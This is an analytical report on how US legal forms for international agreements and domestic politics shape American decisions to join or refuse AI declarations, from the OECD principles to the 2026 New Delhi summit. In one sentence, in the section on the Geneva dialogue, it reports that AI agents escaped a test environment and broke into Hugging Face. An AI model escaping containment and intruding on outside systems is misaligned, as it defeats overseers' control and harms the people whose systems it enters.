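# Why the United States Joins or Refuses Multilateral AI Agreements

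## How the United States enters international agreements

A multilateral AI agreement is a commitment that several governments make together about artificial intelligence, for example on testing advanced systems, the supply of chips or the military use of AI. The United States has signed some international AI declarations and refused others. It has also founded a group of countries to secure the supply of chips, and has signed but not ratified one binding AI treaty. Domestic politics may account for much of this record, through the president's policy, the number of friendly senators, the electoral calendar, the state of the economy, and pressure from companies and voters. The influence of these factors varies between agreements, because a president can make international commitments in several legal forms, and who must approve a commitment depends on its form.

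### Four legal forms

The best known form is the Article II treaty. Under that article of the Constitution, the president may ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present approve it, and the House of Representatives has no vote. A congressional-executive agreement needs a simple majority in both houses, and Congress can authorize it before or after negotiations. The president makes a sole executive agreement on his own constitutional authority, without a vote in Congress. All three are equally binding under international law.

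Nonbinding instruments, such as summit declarations, joint statements and memorandums between two agencies, create no legal obligation, and the executive branch can conclude them without asking Congress. When the White House (2025) published the general terms of a trade deal with the United Kingdom, it noted that the document "does not constitute a legally binding agreement".

| Legal form | Who must agree in the United States | Legally binding? | Example |
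|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty with Russia |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and majorities in both houses | Yes | The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | A recent security agreement with Ukraine |
| Nonbinding instrument | The president or an executive agency | No | The 2025 trade terms with the United Kingdom |

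The limits of the sole executive agreement are the least certain. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) reports that most commentators confine it to matters within the president's independent powers, such as recognising foreign governments and settling claims against them. The State Department has gone further, citing only the president's power to conduct foreign relations for some binding agreements, including multilateral economic agreements with Indo-Pacific countries (Congressional Research Service, *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, 2026). Courts have said little about how far that power extends. A president who wanted a binding AI agreement without a vote in Congress could therefore cite precedents, though not secure ones.

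### One treaty from negotiation to law

New START passed through most of the stages at which a treaty can fail. Before negotiating any binding agreement, an agency must submit a draft text and a legal basis to the State Department and get its clearance. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by the office that checks federal agencies for Congress, describes this step, the Circular 175 procedure. Negotiators must then agree on a text with the other side. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, agreeing to cut the two countries' strategic nuclear stockpiles by 30 percent.

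Signing a treaty does not make it binding on the United States. The president must next send it to the Senate, a step called transmittal. If the president declines to do so, the treaty remains unratified without a Senate vote.

A treaty needs the advice and consent of two-thirds of the senators present. *Rational Treaties* (Yoo 2011) notes that Obama's own party could supply only 59 votes in mid-2010, eight short of the 67 he would need with every senator present. The Senate approved New START that December, but the Law of the Sea Convention, which sets rules for the use of the oceans, has been before the Senate since 1994. *Treaties' End* (Hathaway 2008) attributed the delay to a small but determined opposition.

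The president can still decline to ratify a treaty after the Senate approves it, because the president, not the Senate, ratifies treaties. New START entered into force in February 2011, only after both the United States and Russia had ratified it.

The remaining stage is implementing legislation, which Congress never passes for some treaties. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations human rights treaty, it declared that the substantive articles were not self-executing, so American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law. New START mostly concerned the government's own missiles and bombers, which the president commands. An AI treaty that obliged private companies to open their data centres to inspectors would be harder to implement, because a president needs statutory authority to impose such duties.

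A congressional-executive agreement usually takes fewer steps than a treaty. The United States signed NAFTA in December 1992, and in 1993 Congress used a single statute to approve it and change domestic law to match. Unlike a treaty, a congressional-executive agreement needs a House vote.

### How often presidents use each form

Presidents long ago stopped relying mainly on the Senate to approve international agreements. Bradley (2024), in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, cites a State Department tally of 702 Article II treaties and 11,698 executive agreements of all kinds from 1939 to 1989. Hathaway tried to isolate the executive agreements that Congress had authorised. She counted 2,744 of these congressional-executive agreements and 375 Article II treaties from 1980 to 2000, a ratio of about seven to one.

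The count of 2,744 executive agreements is less certain than it looks, because such agreements rarely cite the law that authorises them. Hathaway and a research assistant therefore searched the statutes for a law that could have authorised the agreements on each subject. They found one for every named subject, but identified none for the 782 agreements categorised as "Other". Excluding those still gives a ratio of about five to one.

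Congress usually did not vote on the agreements themselves. Most rested on broad powers that it had granted in advance, sometimes decades earlier, and more than 800 dealt with subjects covered by the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. Hathaway found that Congress approved only a small number after seeing the negotiated text. A president who prefers this form for an AI agreement therefore needs either an existing statute broad enough to cover it or a new vote in Congress.

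Hathaway's figures for multilateral agreements matter most here, and they differ from the headline ratio. Of the agreements with more than two parties, 152 were executive agreements and 130 were Article II treaties. She writes that the vast majority of multilateral agreements take the congressional-executive route, but these figures put the share at about 54 percent, so the treaty is still a normal choice for agreements among many countries.

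### Whether the forms are interchangeable

The mainstream view among American lawyers has been that a president who lacks the support of 67 senators can send the same text to both houses and ask for simple majorities. The American Law Institute's 1987 restatement of foreign relations law, an influential summary, described this kind of agreement, known as a congressional-executive agreement, as an alternative to the treaty "in every instance". On that view, Woodrow Wilson could have resubmitted the Treaty of Versailles to both houses after the Senate rejected it.

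Myres McDougal and Asher Lans defended this position in the 1940s by pointing out that the Constitution mentions "agreements" and "compacts" with foreign powers where it restricts the states. They inferred that its drafters knew of forms other than the treaty and did not deny them to the federal government. Fifty years later, Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued that the elections and legislation of the 1940s had in effect amended the Constitution. Laurence Tribe replied that the text gives only one procedure. He also objected that if an agreement can take the form of a statute, Congress could in theory commit the country to it over the president's veto.

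Yoo takes a middle position, in which treaties are for major military and political commitments and congressional-executive agreements are for commerce and finance, which Congress already regulates. AI agreements would fall into both categories, because an accord on chip exports looks like commerce and limits on military systems look like arms control.

Hathaway's evidence fits none of these theories well. In the two decades she studied, extradition and human rights agreements went only through the Senate, which is hard to reconcile with full interchangeability. But both forms were used for investment, fisheries and several other fields, so subject matter doesn't cleanly divide them either. She attributes the pattern to history and politics, and the State Department's official criteria do little to change it. The department's lawyers must weigh eight factors, including the risks to the nation,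 the effect on state law and the urgency of the deal. Hathaway thinks only two of them, past practice and the preference of Congress, help in choosing between a treaty and a congressional-executive agreement.

The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether a president can seek approval of an international agreement by joint resolution instead of by a two-thirds vote of the Senate. The Senate itself is mainly what restrains a president, because a majority can vote down the resolution if it believes the president is evading the two-thirds rule.

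### Why a president would ask for a vote

Presidents can often enter international agreements without the legislature's approval, yet they sometimes seek it and risk delay, amendments and public defeat. The law professor John Setear, in *The President's Rational Choice of a Treaty's Preratification Pathway*, explains this choice as a signal to other governments. They cannot see how seriously a president takes a promise, but they can see him spend time and political favours to get it approved. A president who expected to break the promise would have little reason to make that effort.

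Yoo refines the argument by separating the signal an agreement sends before it takes effect from the strength of the commitment afterwards. A treaty is a stronger signal because winning two-thirds of the Senate is harder than winning a majority in each house. Once in force, however, a congressional-executive agreement is the stronger commitment in his view, because ending a statute is harder than leaving a treaty. Hathaway also regards the congressional-executive agreement as the more reliable promise, but Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, found that treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements.

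The signalling theory works best when the president has a real choice about whether to use a treaty. In 2015, when Secretary of State John Kerry was asked why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he told a House committee that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". If he was right, the lack of a treaty mostly reflected the difficulty of getting one through the Senate, and Iran could infer little from it about Obama's intentions.

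### The rise of nonbinding instruments

Presidents have been sending the Senate fewer treaties: about 23 a year under Bill Clinton, 12 under George W. Bush and five under Obama, then five in total during the first three and a half years of Donald Trump's first term. The Senate's two-thirds requirement cannot fully explain this decline, because binding executive agreements, which don't need that vote, also fell, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. Nonbinding instruments grew over the same years. Bradley and his two co-authors collected more than 3,000 of them, partly through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. Their collection is incomplete, and older records are scarcer, which somewhat exaggerates the growth. But officials they interviewed also described growth in nonbinding instruments, as did most of the specialists they surveyed abroad, including some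 in countries without a comparable two-thirds rule.

Nonbinding agreements appeal to the executive branch because it maintains that it can make them on practically any subject, and until recently it did not have to tell Congress about them. Regulators abroad also like how quickly they can be made. These agreements can still contain substantive terms. Of more than 2,400 formal nonbinding agreements in the collection, 20 percent mention inspections and 24 percent refer to settling disputes. Those shares come largely from keyword searches, so they do not measure how intrusive the inspections are. Some nonbinding agreements also gain legal force at home. American bank regulators wrote the international Basel standards into binding rules, and Congress passed a law to carry out the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep conflict diamonds off the market.

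### What Congress gets to know

Congress has mostly responded by requiring disclosure. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress every binding international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days of its entry into force. In December 2022 Congress extended the requirement to some nonbinding instruments, effective September 2023. The department must now report monthly, include each instrument's text and legal authority, and publish most of this material within 120 days.

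A nonbinding instrument qualifies for reporting to Congress if it could reasonably have a significant impact on foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. Instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are exempt. This exemption leaves a wide gap for military AI, although the Congressional Research Service found a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy in the State Department's reports.

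The reports give little detail. A list that the State Department (2026) sent in January covers twelve instruments, from health agreements with African governments to arrangements for Caribbean states to take in people deported from the United States who are citizens of other countries, and it gives one paragraph on the president's Article II powers as the legal authority for all of them. GAO found that the department had reported 90 of 311 agreements and instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025. It also noted that agencies need State Department clearance before concluding a binding instrument but not a nonbinding one. Congress can learn of an AI declaration under this system and object to it, but the reporting duty gives it no vote.

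### Two-level games and win-sets

The political scientist Robert Putnam's two-level game helps connect these approval rules to diplomacy. In this model, a leader bargains with foreign governments and domestic groups at the same time, and needs a deal that both will accept. Each side's win-set is the range of deals that would win approval at home, so a deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

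Suppose the United States and a partner are negotiating how many times a year, from one to ten, each may inspect the other's AI data centres. Of 100 senators, 40 would accept up to ten inspections, 22 would accept up to six, ten would accept up to three, and 28 would reject any. An Article II treaty needs 67 votes if all senators are present. A congressional-executive agreement needs a majority, but opponents can usually filibuster the bill, blocking a vote until 60 senators agree to end debate. Assume the House would pass the bill.

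| Inspections a year | Senators in favour | Article II treaty (67 votes) | Congressional-executive agreement (60 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 72 | Passes | Passes |
| 4 to 6 | 62 | Fails | Passes |
| 7 to 10 | 40 | Fails | Fails |

The win-set is one to three inspections for a treaty and one to six for a congressional-executive agreement, even though senators' preferences are the same in both cases. If the partner's legislature insists on at least five, the two countries can agree on five or six through a congressional-executive agreement but cannot reach a deal by treaty.

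A small win-set, the range of agreements the Senate would ratify, can also help a negotiator. If the partner is asking for six inspections but would settle for two, the president can truthfully answer that the Senate will not ratify more than three. He may get his way, though the partner could also walk out. Real senators are less predictable than this example assumes, since they trade votes across issues and care who the president is.

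### Three decisions to explain

Such approval rules affect the three choices the United States faces over AI very differently. The executive branch can sign a declaration on its own, so Senate opposition alone cannot explain why a president refuses one. The explanation has to start with what the president and his advisers want and who influences them.

Joining a compute accord can also begin with a signature. A compute accord is an agreement between governments on AI chips, the equipment and materials used to make them, or access to the data centres that use them. According to ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute in Washington, the Pax Silica Declaration, the American-led framework for chip supply chains, had seven signatories at its launch in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026, while 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. Carrying out an accord on chips can require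 export licences, tariffs or public money. These all depend on powers that Congress has granted, and they affect what companies can sell.

Joint enforcement means letting other states or an international body check compliance, judge disputes or impose penalties. A president can promise it in a nonbinding declaration, but foreign inspectors would need authority under American law to enter a private American data centre against its owner's wishes. Unless existing statutes provided that authority, Congress would have to pass a law, so members who had no say over the declaration would have a vote.

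## Which AI agreements the United States has joined or refused

From May 2019 to the end of 2024, the United States agreed to all twelve of the main multilateral AI documents on which it had to take a position. Since January 2025 it has agreed to five and refused three. Only one of these twenty was legally binding, so in almost every case the president could decide without asking Congress.

| Date | Forum and document | Legal form | Did China take part? | What the United States did |
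|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | Nonbinding | No | Joined |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | Nonbinding | Yes | Joined |
| Feb 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | Nonbinding | Yes | Joined |
| Oct 2023 | G7 Hiroshima process, principles and code of conduct | Nonbinding | No | Joined |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Nonbinding | Yes | Signed |
| Nov 2023 | Political declaration on military AI and autonomy | Nonbinding | No | Led |
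| Mar 2024 | UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Nonbinding | Yes | Led |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Nonbinding | No | Signed |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity | Nonbinding | Yes, led | Joined the consensus |
| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Binding | No | Signed, not ratified |
| Sept 2024 | Blueprint for action on military AI, Seoul | Nonbinding | No | Joined |
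| Sept 2024 | UN Global Digital Compact | Nonbinding | Yes | Joined the consensus |
| Feb 2025 | Paris AI summit statement | Nonbinding | Yes | Refused |
| June 2025 | G7 statement on AI for prosperity | Nonbinding | No | Joined |
| Aug 2025 | UN resolution creating the AI panel and dialogue | Nonbinding | Yes | Let it pass by consensus |
| Dec 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | Nonbinding | No | Led |
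| Feb 2026 | Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | Nonbinding | No | Refused |
| Feb 2026 | UN appointment of the AI panel | Nonbinding | Yes | Voted against |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi AI summit declaration | Nonbinding | Yes | Signed |
| June 2026 | Joint Statement on AI Opportunity | Nonbinding | No | Led |
| July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | No text to sign | Yes | Took part at working level |

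The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles during Donald Trump's first term. A month later the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them. The Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI models, and the Bletchley and Seoul summits dealt with the safety of such models. UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, when the United States was not a member.

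### Military AI, the G7 and the G20

The United States helped start the diplomacy on military AI. In February 2023 it joined China and dozens of other countries in a modest call to action at The Hague, then gathered signatures for its own declaration on the responsible military use of AI. It also endorsed the blueprint from the next summit, in Seoul, but China did not.

Reuters reported on 5 February 2026 that 35 of the 85 countries attending the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, had signed a set of principles, but that the United States and China had not.

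The United States has agreed more readily on AI within the G7. Four months after refusing the Paris statement, the Trump administration joined the other six members in a statement on AI for prosperity at their summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The group continued to work on AI in 2026. Participants at a July meeting counted a G7 open-source initiative among the summer's gains, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

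The United States can refuse an agreement that covers AI for reasons that have little to do with AI. It boycotted the November 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, where the other leaders adopted a declaration with passages on AI. Trump's stated grievance was South Africa's treatment of its white minority. The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and is due to host the leaders in Miami in mid-December.

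### The refusal in Paris

The United States did not sign the closing statement of the AI Action Summit, which France hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. Britain did not sign either. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, 61 countries and regional blocs signed it, including China.

Vice President JD Vance gave the administration's public reasons in a speech on the second day of the summit. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reported that he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and insisted that American AI stay free of ideological bias and censorship. His specific complaints were about two European laws, the Digital Services Act on online platforms and the GDPR on privacy. Neither appears in the Paris statement, which imposed no rules on companies,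 so the speech explains the administration's attitude better than its objection to the statement.

Accounts of the negotiations match the statement's text more closely. CSIS relayed reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, listed existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN as American objections. Most of these subjects appear in the statement, which Digital Watch reproduced as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Existential risk does not, so either the negotiators had removed it from an earlier draft or the European Policy Centre was mistaken.

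Timing may also have mattered, because the new administration had little time to bargain over the wording. Preparations for the summit began while Joe Biden was president, and the Council of the European Union's copy of the statement (2025) shows that a version was ready for adoption by 7 February, 18 days into Trump's term.

Britain gave different reasons. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

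### The vote against the UN panel

In the Paris statement, governments also reaffirmed a plan for a UN scientific panel on AI and a UN global dialogue on how to govern it. They had first agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, with American support.

The Trump administration at first let the plan go ahead. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States could have forced a vote, as it did at the same meeting on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that resolution.

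The American position hardened within weeks. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, also by CSIS, describes the United States as absent from the dialogue's launch and the only country to push back. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly met to appoint the panel's 40 members, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The appointments passed by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, though Ukraine supported the panel and objected only to Russia's nominee. About 70 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote, so the tally overstates how many governments actively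 opposed the American position. But close American partners such as Israel and South Korea joined a European Union statement welcoming the panel.

The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

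The UN panel's task is to write an annual report reviewing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and it has no power to regulate. The US objection makes more sense as a worry that a UN body that defines AI's risks could strengthen later calls for UN rules. The US representative also objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which leaves open whether Washington would have accepted a different one.

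### The signature in New Delhi

The United States endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which India published on 21 February, nine days after the UN vote. India had planned to release it a day earlier but waited to collect more signatures, according to the Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

The United States signed an AI Impact Summit declaration whose wording was already circulating two days before the country voted against the UN panel. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, matches the final version almost word for word, so the signature was not a retreat from the vote.

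Kratsios led the American delegation. In his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He complained that the UN dialogue maintained an atmosphere of fear, and urged countries to avoid international efforts that are "purely symbolic" or require them to give up their self-determination. Signing the New Delhi declaration was odd by that standard, because it committed nobody to anything specific. Kratsios did not mention the declaration in the speech, so the reasons for signing have to be inferred.

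Several observers pointed to the declaration's weakness. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the US signature shows some openness to voluntary cooperation from an administration that opposes binding rules and new international bodies. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, noted that the declaration sets no firm expectations on testing, disclosure or liability. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, told AFP that American support showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

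Commercial interests may also explain the US position. Kratsios used the summit to announce new financing, a volunteer corps and other help for countries that buy American AI. India also joined Pax Silica on the sidelines. These interests gave the US government good reason not to embarrass its host.

### The two texts compared

The Paris and New Delhi documents cover much of the same ground, which makes the differences between them informative.

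| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Signatories reaffirm their commitment to the UN panel and dialogue, and cite several UN documents | No reference to the UN; cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" |
| Rights and equality | AI should be based on human rights; gender equality and linguistic diversity | No reference to human rights or gender; humanity should share the benefits |
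| Safety | Praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits; further work on transparency and risks to reliable information | Security is important; support for voluntary measures led by industry |
| Environment | AI should be sustainable for the planet; an international discussion and an observatory on energy use | Energy-efficient AI; voluntary principles and a playbook |
| Work | A network of observatories on jobs; working conditions and social dialogue | Retraining; voluntary principles and a playbook |
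| Competition | Avoid market concentration | No reference to market concentration |
| Growth | Conditions for innovation and industrial development | Wide adoption of AI to drive economic and social development |

The Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration were both nonbinding, but the New Delhi drafters emphasized this more. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in their declaration and once in the Paris statement, where it describes commitments made at earlier summits. The declaration also uses weaker verbs. Its endorsers mostly "take note of" or "recognize" initiatives, whereas those in Paris had "launched" some and reaffirmed a "commitment" to others.

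The New Delhi text still addresses the environment and poorer countries, but in softer words. It acknowledges AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources, and much of it concerns access for countries that lack computing power. It drops all references to the UN, human rights, gender equality and market concentration.

The UN clause is the most likely reason the United States refused to sign in Paris. The European Policy Centre reported an American objection to it, India's text left it out, and the United States later voted against the panel that the clause endorsed. Yet in August 2025, six months after Paris, the United States let the resolution creating that panel pass by consensus. This may be because staying silent during a consensus is a weaker endorsement than signing.

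Other clauses could also explain the US decision. In New Delhi, Kratsios dismissed climate and equity as ideological obsessions that serve as excuses for bureaucratic control. The two documents differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which clause mattered.

Like the United States, Britain refused to sign in Paris and then signed in New Delhi. It did so under the same prime minister, so a change in the text or the host could have moved both countries without any change in American politics. But Britain's stated reason for refusing does not fit this explanation well, because the New Delhi declaration contains even less on national security. Britain may have preferred to stay close to Washington both times.

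### How many endorsed the New Delhi declaration

Published totals for the New Delhi declaration range from 88 to 92, largely because governments kept joining after its release. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on the day of release. A list from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89 names, 87 of them countries. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, reported a total of 91 in March.

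The longest official list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92 names. It adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala to the embassy's list. The best figure is therefore 90 countries and two organisations, the European Union and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. CEPA's "some 91 countries" probably counts the organisations as countries.

### Taking part in Geneva

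The UN dialogue that Kratsios had criticised first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE, a civil-society project, reports in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) that delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers. The United States took part at working level, according to Brookings' account of the summer's summits, so it neither boycotted the meeting nor gave it political weight.

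Attending the meeting did not commit the United States to anything. It ended with a summary by its two chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, which governments did not need to sign. The themes included unequal access to AI, human rights, child protection and international cooperation.

American officials continued to criticize global governance of AI. On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, two months after AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the software platform Hugging Face. Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same month, the United States reached a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents.

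### Which patterns hold

Whether an agreement is binding explains little about which ones the United States has joined or refused, because only one is binding. The United States signed that one, the Council of Europe convention, but has not ratified it. All three documents it refused were nonbinding. Wording may still matter among the nonbinding documents, since the New Delhi text was clearly softer than the Paris one.

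The choice of forum is a somewhat better predictor. Since January 2025 the United States has preferred small groups and groups that it leads: the G7, Pax Silica and the signatories of the AI opportunity statement. Its officials criticize the UN most harshly. But the United States refused the A Coruña declaration, which came from a summit outside the UN, and signed at New Delhi, where the 90 countries included Russia, Iran and China. American leadership predicts acceptance more reliably than the size of the group, though it is unsurprising that a government signs what it wrote.

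Administration officials openly state their preference for growth over safety. When Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, presented the AI opportunity statement in June 2026, he argued that the future of AI depends on who builds first, not on who regulates first (quoted in *India, 34 others sign statement on AI opportunity at Pax Silica Summit*, Business Standard, 2026).

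This preference would not have predicted the US refusal in Paris, however. France had already turned the summit series away from safety and towards investment and adoption, and CSIS observed that AI safety had nearly vanished from the official documents. The United States still refused to sign the Paris statement, although it had signed the much more safety-focused Bletchley Declaration under Biden. The Trump administration also has not abandoned safety work with other countries. It renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Brookings noted in March 2026 that the center still convened an international network of safety institutes.

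China's participation is also a poor predictor of whether the United States will join. In Paris, the United States refused a document that China had signed. In New Delhi both countries joined, and in A Coruña neither did. Their rivalry shows more clearly in the organisations each country builds. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, and participants at the Brookings meeting noted that no Western country was among them. The absence of the United States is hard to count as a refusal without evidence that China sought its signature.

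### Few decisions and several causes

All three refusals were among the eight decisions made after January 2025. If the refusals had fallen at random among the twenty decisions, the chance of this would be 8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18, or about 5 percent. That is fair evidence that something changed in January 2025.

Even this figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the calculation treats the decisions as independent. The same administration made all three refusals, two of them a week apart. The result also depends on which documents count. Four of the twenty were American initiatives that the United States was never going to refuse. Without them, the chance falls slightly, to just under 4 percent, but only 16 decisions remain.

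The calculation also cannot show the cause, because several things changed at once. A Republican president replaced a Democrat, and Republicans took control of the Senate, which ended divided government. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model that month, and Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent. The focus of the summits also shifted from safety towards investment.

All twelve decisions before 2025 came when the president's party lacked a majority in at least one house of Congress, and the United States agreed every time. All three refusals came when Republicans held the presidency and both houses. This correlation is misleading. Congress has no vote on these documents, so there is no plausible way for divided government to make the country more cooperative on AI.

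Only two presidents have made these decisions, over three terms. Trump accepted the OECD and G20 principles in 2019, so either his policy or the documents changed between his terms. Neither his party nor his identity alone explains his decisions in both terms.

Comparing decisions within one administration removes some of this confusion. Between 5 and 21 February 2026, the United States refused the A Coruña declaration, voted against the UN panel and signed in New Delhi. The president, Congress and electoral calendar stayed the same over those 17 days, and the economy hardly had time to change, so these factors cannot explain the different decisions. The explanation must lie in the documents, the forums, the relations with each host or the officials in charge. National politics could still explain why the United States became more selective after January 2025.

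Hosts also complicate the comparison because they write documents with likely signatories in mind. India wanted as many endorsers as possible and produced a text that almost any government could accept. If its drafters left out the UN panel because they expected Washington to object, American politics shaped the declaration before any American official signed it. In two-level game terms, the host aimed for a text inside the American win-set, which for a nonbinding declaration is little more than what the president will accept. A record of signatures understates this influence and omits proposals that governments dropped because they expected the United States to refuse.

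The United States will face new decisions about joining AI agreements in 2027, when Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in Geneva and the UN dialogue meets in New York in May. Trump will still be president, but a newly elected Congress will have taken office.

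## The president's policy and changes of administration

No other American institution has to approve a nonbinding AI declaration, so whether the United States signs one and continues to support it depends on the president's policy. A country usually has to give notice before leaving a binding agreement, and Congress may have written the agreement's terms into statute. But a new president who dislikes a nonbinding declaration can stop sending officials to the meetings, let the funding run out or vote against the next step without breaking any legal obligation.

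A president's policy cannot explain why he signed an agreement if the signature is the only evidence of that policy, because the argument would be circular. Better evidence is what each administration wrote before it had to decide and how it treated the commitments it inherited.

### What Biden and Trump wanted

Joe Biden wrote in an executive order of October 2023 that "harnessing AI for good and realizing its myriad benefits requires mitigating its substantial risks" (quoted in Werbach, 2025, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*). A year later, the U.S. Department of Commerce applied the same idea abroad, calling it "essential" to build an international system for identifying and reducing AI's risks.

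Biden used export controls as well as cooperation. In his last days in office, his administration issued the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, thinks Biden saw AI as a race that the United States could lead but might never decisively win. A government with that view has reason both to slow China down and to work with it on shared dangers.

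Trump's officials describe AI as a race with a winner, and their AI Action Plan of July 2025 is subtitled "Winning the Race". In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that AI governance "must be local". He wanted governments to regulate AI sector by sector, mostly by updating existing rules, and warned that fear could hold AI back as it had held back nuclear power. He offered partners help with buying American AI and an initiative to fit their own companies into American systems.

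The administration seems to object to rules that other governments or UN officials write, not to common standards as such. Kratsios said that the United States was not imposing global standards, but Trump had already ordered officials to see that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", according to Okolo (2026), in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*. Okolo notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves partners little in the way of a governance model to adopt.

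Some of this policy predates the decisions it might explain. On 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit opened, Trump cut ties with several UN bodies and ordered a review of every international organisation and treaty the United States belonged to. The review led to a list of withdrawals on 7 January 2026, five weeks before the United States voted against the UN's AI panel. A general distrust of the UN therefore explains the refusal in Paris and the vote in New York fairly well. It is a weaker explanation for August 2025, when the United States let the resolution creating the panel pass, and it does not explain the refusal in A Coruña, where the UN was not the host.

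### What became of Biden's commitments

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to find and undo any measures taken under it that hindered American leadership in AI. His administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May. None of these actions needed a vote in Congress.

The network of AI safety institutes survived in a different form. The Commerce and State departments had launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election. Nine countries and the European Union took part, and the network's mission statement described the members as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The United States was to be the first chair. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the early work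 covered AI-generated content, risk assessment and the testing of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which many AI products run.

In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government says Britain has become the network's coordinator and still lists the United States as a member.

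The new name suits Trump's policy, but his administration may not have been behind it. Britain's Labour government had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name in February 2025. According to Werbach, the administration narrowed the institutes' work to cybersecurity and alignment (whether AI systems do what their makers intend), which is stronger evidence of American influence. Failures in those fields could threaten national security, so this part of Biden's programme still served Trump's aims.

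Biden's programmes for poorer countries fared worse. Okolo found that the State Department's Global AI Research Agenda had stopped operating and that the status of the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which the department had launched with large technology companies in 2024, was unclear. The Trump administration had closed USAID, the foreign aid agency that ran many digital projects, and in July 2025 it dismissed diplomats and experts from the State Department's cyber and digital bureau.

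| Commitment | President who made it | What the next administration did |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | Trump | Kept them |
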